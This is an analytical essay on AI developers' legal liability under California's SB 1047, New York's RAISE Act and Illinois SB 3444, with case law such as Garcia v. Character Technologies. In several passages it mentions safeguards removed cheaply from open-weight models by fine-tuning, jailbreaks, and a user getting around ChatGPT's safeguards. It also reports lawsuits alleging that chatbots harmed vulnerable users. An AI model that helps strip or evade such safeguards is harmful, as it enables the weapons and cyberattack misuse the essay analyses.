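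The company might have argued that the theft was a superseding cause. California courts have considered similar arguments about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the Supreme Court of California held that a woman who left her keys in her car was not liable to someone the thief injured. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court allowed a claim against contractors who had left a bulldozer unlocked, after some young men started it and could not stop it. The court thought the contractors should have secured the bulldozer because it was very dangerous when out of control and it was foreseeable that someone would interfere with it.

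These cases concerned whether the owners had a duty to prevent the theft or misuse, which is a separate issue from causation. Still, the weights of a model capable of causing mass casualties are more like the bulldozer. SB 1047 also settled the question of duty by requiring developers to have reasonable protections against theft, including theft by "advanced persistent threats" (sophisticated, well-funded attackers).

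The company would still have had a good defence if its security was reasonable. If a foreign intelligence service got through excellent protections and stole the model, the resulting deaths would be a critical harm, but the company would not have violated the bill merely because the theft succeeded. It would have had to report a theft that increased the risk of critical harm, but would not have had to shut down the stolen copy, which was outside its control.

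### An open-weight model fine-tuned for under $10 million

In the third case, a company publishes its model's weights. Someone downloads them, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards and add technical knowledge, and uses the modified model to enable an attack.

The original company was the only developer, because fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million created no obligations. According to Mowshowitz's guide, versions fine-tuned for less than that remained the original developer's responsibility.

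The enrolled text supports that conclusion less clearly, because an apparent drafting error limited fine-tuned derivatives to copies whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, read the cost condition literally and described fine-tuned derivatives as needing more than $10 million of computing power and at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The blog was wrong about the operations, since the clause set that number as a maximum.

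Even if a court had read the clause literally and found that the attacker's version was not a derivative, the harm might still have counted. The state could have argued that the original covered model materially enabled the attack, because the attacker could not have made the dangerous version without it. The definition does not require the original model to have been running during the attack. Alternatively, a court could have recognised the drafting error and treated the version as a derivative, as the sponsors evidently intended.

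The missing cases also include some expensive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model with 5 × 10^25 operations for $8 million would have involved too many operations for the new version to be a derivative and cost too little for it to be a covered model. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027, so this gap would probably have become more important.

The harder issue would have been whether the original company had taken reasonable care. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that relied on such safeguards to make an otherwise dangerous model safe would have had trouble defending its decision to publish the weights. The bill also required the developer's testing procedure to assess risks from later modifications.

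A developer could not have tested for every modification, as the committee's staff recognised in June. They noted that the original developer would be responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the computing power needed to qualify as a covered model. But a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that the staff thought roughly right. A developer could have tested some cheap and obvious modifications, such as removing refusals, but not everything that a well-funded group might do below the threshold.

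### A model fine-tuned above both thresholds

In the last case, a second company downloads the open weights and fine-tunes them with 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $30 million. Its new model then materially enables an attack.

The second company would have become a developer and its version a covered model, so the harm would have counted as if the company had trained the model from scratch. The company would have needed its own safety protocol, tests and safeguards.

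Legislators revised the rule for when a company that altered somebody else's model became liable for it several times. According to Brookings, the 16 May version let a company alter another's model indefinitely without taking on liability. By 5 June, a version stopped being a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power that had gone into the original. The June amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations, and the August amendments added the $10 million condition. Calvin explains that one person had to do all of the fine-tuning needed to reach the threshold, so three unconnected companies that each spent $4 million on successive versions would not have become developers. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from splitting the work deliberately.

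The committee's staff and Mowshowitz both say responsibility passed to the company that did the fine-tuning. That is fair for the duties attached to the new model, but the bill did not expressly release the original developer. The original developer's protocol had to address the risk that someone could use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the developer had published weights it knew were dangerous, and the second company had barely changed them, the state could have argued that the original release was still a substantial factor in the attack. That argument would have been much weaker if the second company had added the dangerous ability itself.

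### Critical harm, reasonable care and the cause of the harm

To get a penalty for harm that had already happened, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer violated the bill and that the violation caused the harm. Finding that an event was a critical harm would not have been enough to make a developer liable.

Mowshowitz's guide combines these steps, stating that harms count only if they result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care. The exclusion for the developer's conduct does not mention care, so a disaster could have been a critical harm even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

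The bill listed several considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, so a developer could not have defended itself simply by showing that its competitors had taken no more care than it had.

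The link between the violation and the harm would often have been the hardest part to prove. The penalty clause applied to a violation that "causes" death, injury or damage, but omitted the words "materially enabled". A court would probably have used the substantial factor test here too, but the state would have had to show what difference the violation itself made, which could be much less than the model's overall effect.

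In the first invented example, 2 percent of attacks succeed without the model and 10 percent succeed with it. Suppose reasonable safeguards would have reduced the 10 percent to 6 percent, but the developer did not install them. The model was necessary for 8 of every 10 successful attacks, so a court would probably find that it had materially enabled any particular one. The safeguards would have prevented only 4 of every 10. On those figures alone, the state could prove that an attack was a critical harm and that the developer had been careless, but not that the carelessness had probably caused the attack.

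The state would have needed evidence linking the violation to the particular attack, such as a transcript in which the model answered a request that a standard filter would have blocked. Some violations would have had no such link. If the developer's only failure had been to publish its safety protocol a month late, the delay would almost certainly have made no difference to the attackers, and the company would not have owed a penalty for the deaths.

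## Whether developers should answer for what users do

Most of the disasters that SB 1047's drafters had in mind begin with someone who wants to cause harm. The bill would have required developers to guard against such people. Its critics thought this put responsibility on the wrong party, and the dispute continued in later laws and in the courts.

### The case for blaming the user

The California Chamber of Commerce objected in April 2024 that developers might have to answer for later uses of their models that they could not control. It argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer could not foresee every harmful use, let alone block it. Chamber of Progress, in a letter that State of California quotes, complained that the bill made developers guard against harm by "subsequent third parties who make use of the model". Both groups were responding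 to the March version. R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, also about an early version, objected to making developers liable for "actions beyond their control".

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known version of this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024). He distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which serves a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or a guided bomb is an application. If motor makers were liable whenever somebody used a motor harmfully, Ng argues, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted legislators to regulate applications instead. Ng wrote this before the June amendments and was criticizing the term "hazardous capability", but he repeated the objection after the veto in *A victory for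 innovation and open source*.

Meta, which releases open-weight models, told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage such releases by exposing developers to liability they could not manage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed publicly with Ng that the law should regulate applications.

Three prominent criticisms appeared in the first week of August, when the 3 July text was current. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that criminal law already prohibited making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks, so the state should punish that conduct rather than regulate AI models. Li (2024) wrote that the bill held the original developer liable for misuse along with the person responsible. She thought no developer could "predict every possible use of their model". In a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats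 (2024), Zoe Lofgren warned about open-weight models in particular. Reason quotes her as writing that the bill would make the original developer "liable for a party misusing their technology downstream", and that developers would respond by no longer releasing such models.

### The case for a duty on developers

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the bill asked developers for precautions rather than guarantees. They had to test their models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps if they found it. The largest companies had already promised to do this voluntarily. Wiener also argued that the dangers were well known, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a possible threat from their models.

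Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports his argument that, for open-weight models, the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening people who built on their work. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to critical House Democrats, describes protecting open source as one of the bill's goals.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill from the spring. Bengio told the Senate committee that developers should test systems above a certain level of capability and apply suitable safeguards, and Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". In August, they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter calling the bill a bare minimum. The four pointed out that it did not even make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful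 it was, which is close to the rule Ng imagined for motor makers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to both Ng and Li. *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* compares the Attorney General's power to sue with the liability that makers of cars, aircraft and medicines already accept. *Dear Fei-Fei* correctly disputes Li's description of what the bill did when somebody misused a model. A user's crime alone would not have made the developer liable, because the state would also have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties.

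The leading AI companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic wanted the law to focus on companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and Brookings credits it with the August change that limited the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, mainly because it preferred federal rules. Lovely notes in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI's letter offered few arguments of its own and relied partly on objections from members of Congress.

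### Which criticisms the August amendments met

| Critic | Version criticised | Objection | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | 20 March | Developers would answer for uses beyond their control | The duty remained, with a standard of reasonable care |
| Ng | Before 20 June | The law should regulate applications | "Hazardous capability" had gone in June, but the bill still regulated models |
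| Andreessen Horowitz | 3 July | New civil liability, and perjury charges over risk statements | Perjury removed; civil penalties limited to cases of harm or imminent threat |
| Li | 3 July | Liability for misuse, and a "kill switch" that would damage open source | Shutdown duty expressly limited to models the developer controlled; duty to guard against misuse remained |
| Lofgren | 3 July | Developers would stop releasing open-weight models | The duty to take care before release remained |

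The August amendments dealt well with complaints about penalties and shutdown. A letter circulated by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Even before the amendments, perjury required a person to state something they knew to be false, so a mistaken prediction about users would not have qualified. The final bill replaced the perjury provision with ordinary civil liability for false statements.

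Li's point about shutdown was more reasonable. According to Brookings, the June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener told Lofgren on 11 August that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and the final text made this explicit.

The main objection still applied, since the developer still had to take reasonable care to stop other people from using its model to cause a critical harm. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, a venture capital association, described the bill as covering foreseeable harms "even those not directly resulting from the model itself". That description was too broad, because the harm had to be critical, but it was correct that the developer had to consider other people's conduct.

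### Whether developers were already liable

Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that people could already sue AI developers, and that this liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz claimed the reverse. If Wiener was right, the bill mostly spelled out an obligation that developers already had.

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. This rule has no minimum number of victims or threshold of computing power, so in that sense existing law was much broader than SB 1047. Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded in a 2024 report for RAND that AI developers already faced considerable exposure under tort law, especially if they released models without rigorous safety practices. They also stressed how uncertain the outcome of such cases would be.

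Much of that uncertainty is about liability for other people's wrongdoing. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to reach him, and one forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because it had created a foreseeable risk of reckless driving.

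In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a girl killed by a driver who was using FaceTime. The parents argued that Apple had patented a way to lock FaceTime for people who are driving but had not installed it. The court held that Apple had no duty to them to install it, even though people obviously use phones while driving.

A model that explains how to make a weapon falls between these cases. Unlike the station, which encouraged the race, the developer does not encourage the attack. But the model gives far more specific help than a phone gives a bad driver, so a court could have ruled either way.

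Andreessen Horowitz's own argument was weaker: contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. This doesn't apply to people killed in an attack, because they have no contract with the developer and their families would be suing over deaths. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, but for a different reason. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a huge gas leak. Companies that lose revenue because hackers shut down a supplier could face the same problem.

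The firm was right that the bill would have added something new. It would have let the Attorney General seek penalties based on training costs, and it would have settled by statute that developers had a duty to consider misuse. Brookings describes the bill as largely clarifying what reasonable care meant, which is a fair description of its effect on the standard of care but understates the importance of removing doubt about the duty.

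Scholars also disagreed about the bill's approach. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming* that the bill's safeguards seemed like "overkill" for an AI designed to write poetry. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks ordinary negligence law requires too little. He has proposed strict liability and punitive damages for some AI harms, partly because victims who sue for negligence must identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken.

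### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study accident law often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. CalChamber's rule seems to meet that standard, since an attacker can prevent an attack at no cost by not carrying it out.

The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, who already faces life in prison. An individual attacker also could not compensate the victims of a $500 million disaster. Holding the developer responsible would not excuse the attacker, because the law can hold both responsible for the same harm.

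A developer that runs its model on its own servers can filter every user's requests at once, though filters also block scientists and security workers with good reasons to ask. Judges sometimes define reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter costs $20 million a year, including lost business, and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an expected $25 million of harm each year, so a careful developer would install it. But if most attackers could switch to an equally capable model, the chance might fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The filter would then prevent $5 million of expected harm a year and would not be worth its cost.

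Sometimes a third party is in the best position to prevent harm. Change Healthcare's owner, for example, could have added multi-factor authentication at very little cost, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. But the developer's safeguards are still useful, particularly since nobody can rely on every hospital and water plant to protect itself.

### Whether misuse is foreseeable

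Negligence law does not usually require a defendant to foresee the details of an accident, only the general kind of harm. Li was right that developers cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model, but a developer can know that somebody will ask about nerve agents without knowing who or when.

The companies' own conduct makes it hard to claim that no one could foresee their models being misused for the weapons and cyberattacks named in SB 1047. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that outside experts had examined whether GPT-4 could help with conventional and unconventional weapons. In a later letter, House Science Committee Democrats accepted that malicious people could abuse open-source models, but called the misuse that the bill focused on speculative.

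Li's objection is stronger for the unnamed dangers in category (D) and for the first developer to discover an unexpected ability in a model, but the standard of reasonable care already allowed for both.

### What an open-weight developer can still control

After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot see what people ask it, block their requests, suspend their accounts or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Ng noted that there was no known defence against people who fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards. He added that users could jailbreak closed models too, but a closed model's developer can at least notice a new jailbreak and respond.

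An open-weight developer therefore has nearly all of its control before release. It can test how dangerous a determined attacker might make the model, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. The company fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats from the data for small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right papers.

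These methods weaken the claim that open-weight developers can do nothing about misuse, but they do not answer Lofgren's concern. If testing showed that a model could materially help with a biological weapon and that cheap fine-tuning would undo every safeguard, reasonable care might have required the developer not to publish the weights. In that case, the bill would have stopped an open release while allowing a closed one. Its supporters could defend that result on the grounds that a developer that gives up all later control should be more certain about safety beforehand. They could not fairly say that the bill left open-weight models unaffected.

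### Motors, cars, guns and fertiliser

The comparison with motors is misleading in one respect. A motor maker never learns that a customer is building a guided bomb, and the motor works whatever it is used for, whereas a hosted model receives the attacker's questions and can refuse to answer them. The same company often runs both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so the two are harder to separate than a motor and a blender. The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose makers also cannot see how their product is used after releasing it.

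Ng also assumed that SB 1047 was harsher than it was. Under ordinary product liability law, the maker of a sound, general-purpose component is usually not responsible for a dangerous product that somebody else builds with it. The bill would similarly have excused a developer that took reasonable care.

Marcus's comparison with cars supports a duty to design for foreseeable accidents. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in collisions, because collisions are a predictable result of driving. But carmakers are not normally liable when a driver deliberately runs people over, and SB 1047 dealt mainly with deliberate attacks.

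A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Its exceptions include cases where the maker knowingly broke the laws on gun sales. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court applied the law and unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American manufacturers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Congress chose to give gun makers this exemption, so it is weak evidence of what negligence law requires of other industries.

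The critics' best comparison is fertiliser. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued companies that made the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) because the product was safe for its ordinary use and the bombers had turned it into something else. A developer could argue the same about an open-weight model that attackers had heavily modified. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that helped attackers work out how to build a bomb.

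By contrast, federal rules require distributors of controlled prescription drugs to look out for suspicious orders, even though someone else commits the eventual misuse. A distributor, like a company that hosts a model, can see what its customers request and can refuse. This comparison seems closer to SB 1047's approach than those with motors, cars, guns or fertiliser, but it offers little guidance on products that the supplier can no longer monitor.

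### New York's rule on intervening people

New York's legislature addressed the problem directly in 2025. In the RAISE Act as passed that year, the New York State Senate text provided that harm by "an intervening human actor" did not result from a developer's activities unless the case met three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
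- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the conduct.

SB 1047 had no such clause. The first condition resembles what California courts would probably have required anyway, but the second is stricter than ordinary foreseeability. If a developer releases a model to 100 million people, it is foreseeable that one of them will try to make a weapon. The developer could still argue that a successful attack was not *probable*, especially if its safeguards stopped nearly everyone. A strict reading could therefore have excluded the rare catastrophes the law was written for. A court might have avoided this by asking only whether attempts at misuse were probable, which fits the clause's reference to the person's "conduct".

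The third condition would have worked well for a hosted model, because the developer could reasonably have prevented any misuse that an ordinary filter would have blocked. For an open-weight model, the only effective precaution might be to keep the weights private. The clause did not mention withholding a model, although a court could have treated that as part of a safety protocol.

The 2026 amendments removed this clause. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead defines catastrophic risk by whether the developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to the harm. It keeps a separate provision that lets a developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

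The legislature removed the clause along with the duties that had made it important, so the removal did not simply make developers more responsible for what users do. The 2025 text required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and prohibited developers from releasing models that created such risks. The amended law mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, report incidents and tell the truth. If a developer promises to filter weapons requests and fails to do so, the state can seek a penalty without showing that anyone used the model in an attack. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Neither version lets victims sue under the Act, but both leave ordinary tort claims in place.

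### Illinois's proposed liability shield

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have used SB 1047's central term to protect developers. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

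The bill's definition of critical harm largely follows New York's 2025 text. Both set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and both cover the same two categories, weapons and autonomous conduct. Quartz (2026) lists developing a weapon as a separate kind of critical harm, but in the bill a weapon counts only if it causes harm on that scale.

Oddly, this design gives developers more protection when more people are harmed. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a filter switched off, and a user makes a nerve agent with the model's help. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and property damage is small, they or their families can sue the developer for negligence. If it kills or seriously injures one more person, the shield applies and all 100 claims fail, unless the developer was reckless. The shield would not cover most attacks by human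 hackers, because the definition has no separate category for them.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, arguing that this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state and local government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Weil told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for very weak requirements. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

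The best argument for a shield is that the prospect of unlimited damages could stop even careful companies from releasing useful models. SB 3444 goes much further than that argument justifies, because it also protects careless companies. The required protocol need only be a "high-level summary", and the bill sets no standard for how well the protocol's safeguards must work. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which has no comparable shield.

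Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. Munis reports that it would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Proposals in Congress also take opposite approaches. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers conditional protection from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. According to the text on congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act would allow claims over a product that was unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

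### Early court rulings

The first major ruling on a harmful act by a chatbot user came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it and that the app lacked proper protections for children.

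In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including claims for negligence and defective design. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

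This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones. No jury decided whether the app had caused the death or whether the companies had been careless.

The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California after his suicide in 2025. In its answer to the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, that November, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards. Although this is only a defendant's argument, it shows that the dispute over developers' responsibility in SB 1047 also arises in ordinary litigation.

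In May 2025, a Georgia court decided an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in OpenAI's favor without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the system could be wrong, and he did not believe or publish the claim. Among other reasons for its ruling, the court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and it rejected the idea that releasing a system known to make mistakes was enough to prove fault.

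Copyright law provides a closer parallel to cases where a user harms somebody else. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let *The New York Times* and other newspapers continue with claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copyright infringement by ChatGPT's users. The judge found it plausible that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that users were getting infringing text. That decision also came before trial, and copyright has its own rules on contributing to other people's violations, so the decision would have limited value in a lawsuit over an attack.
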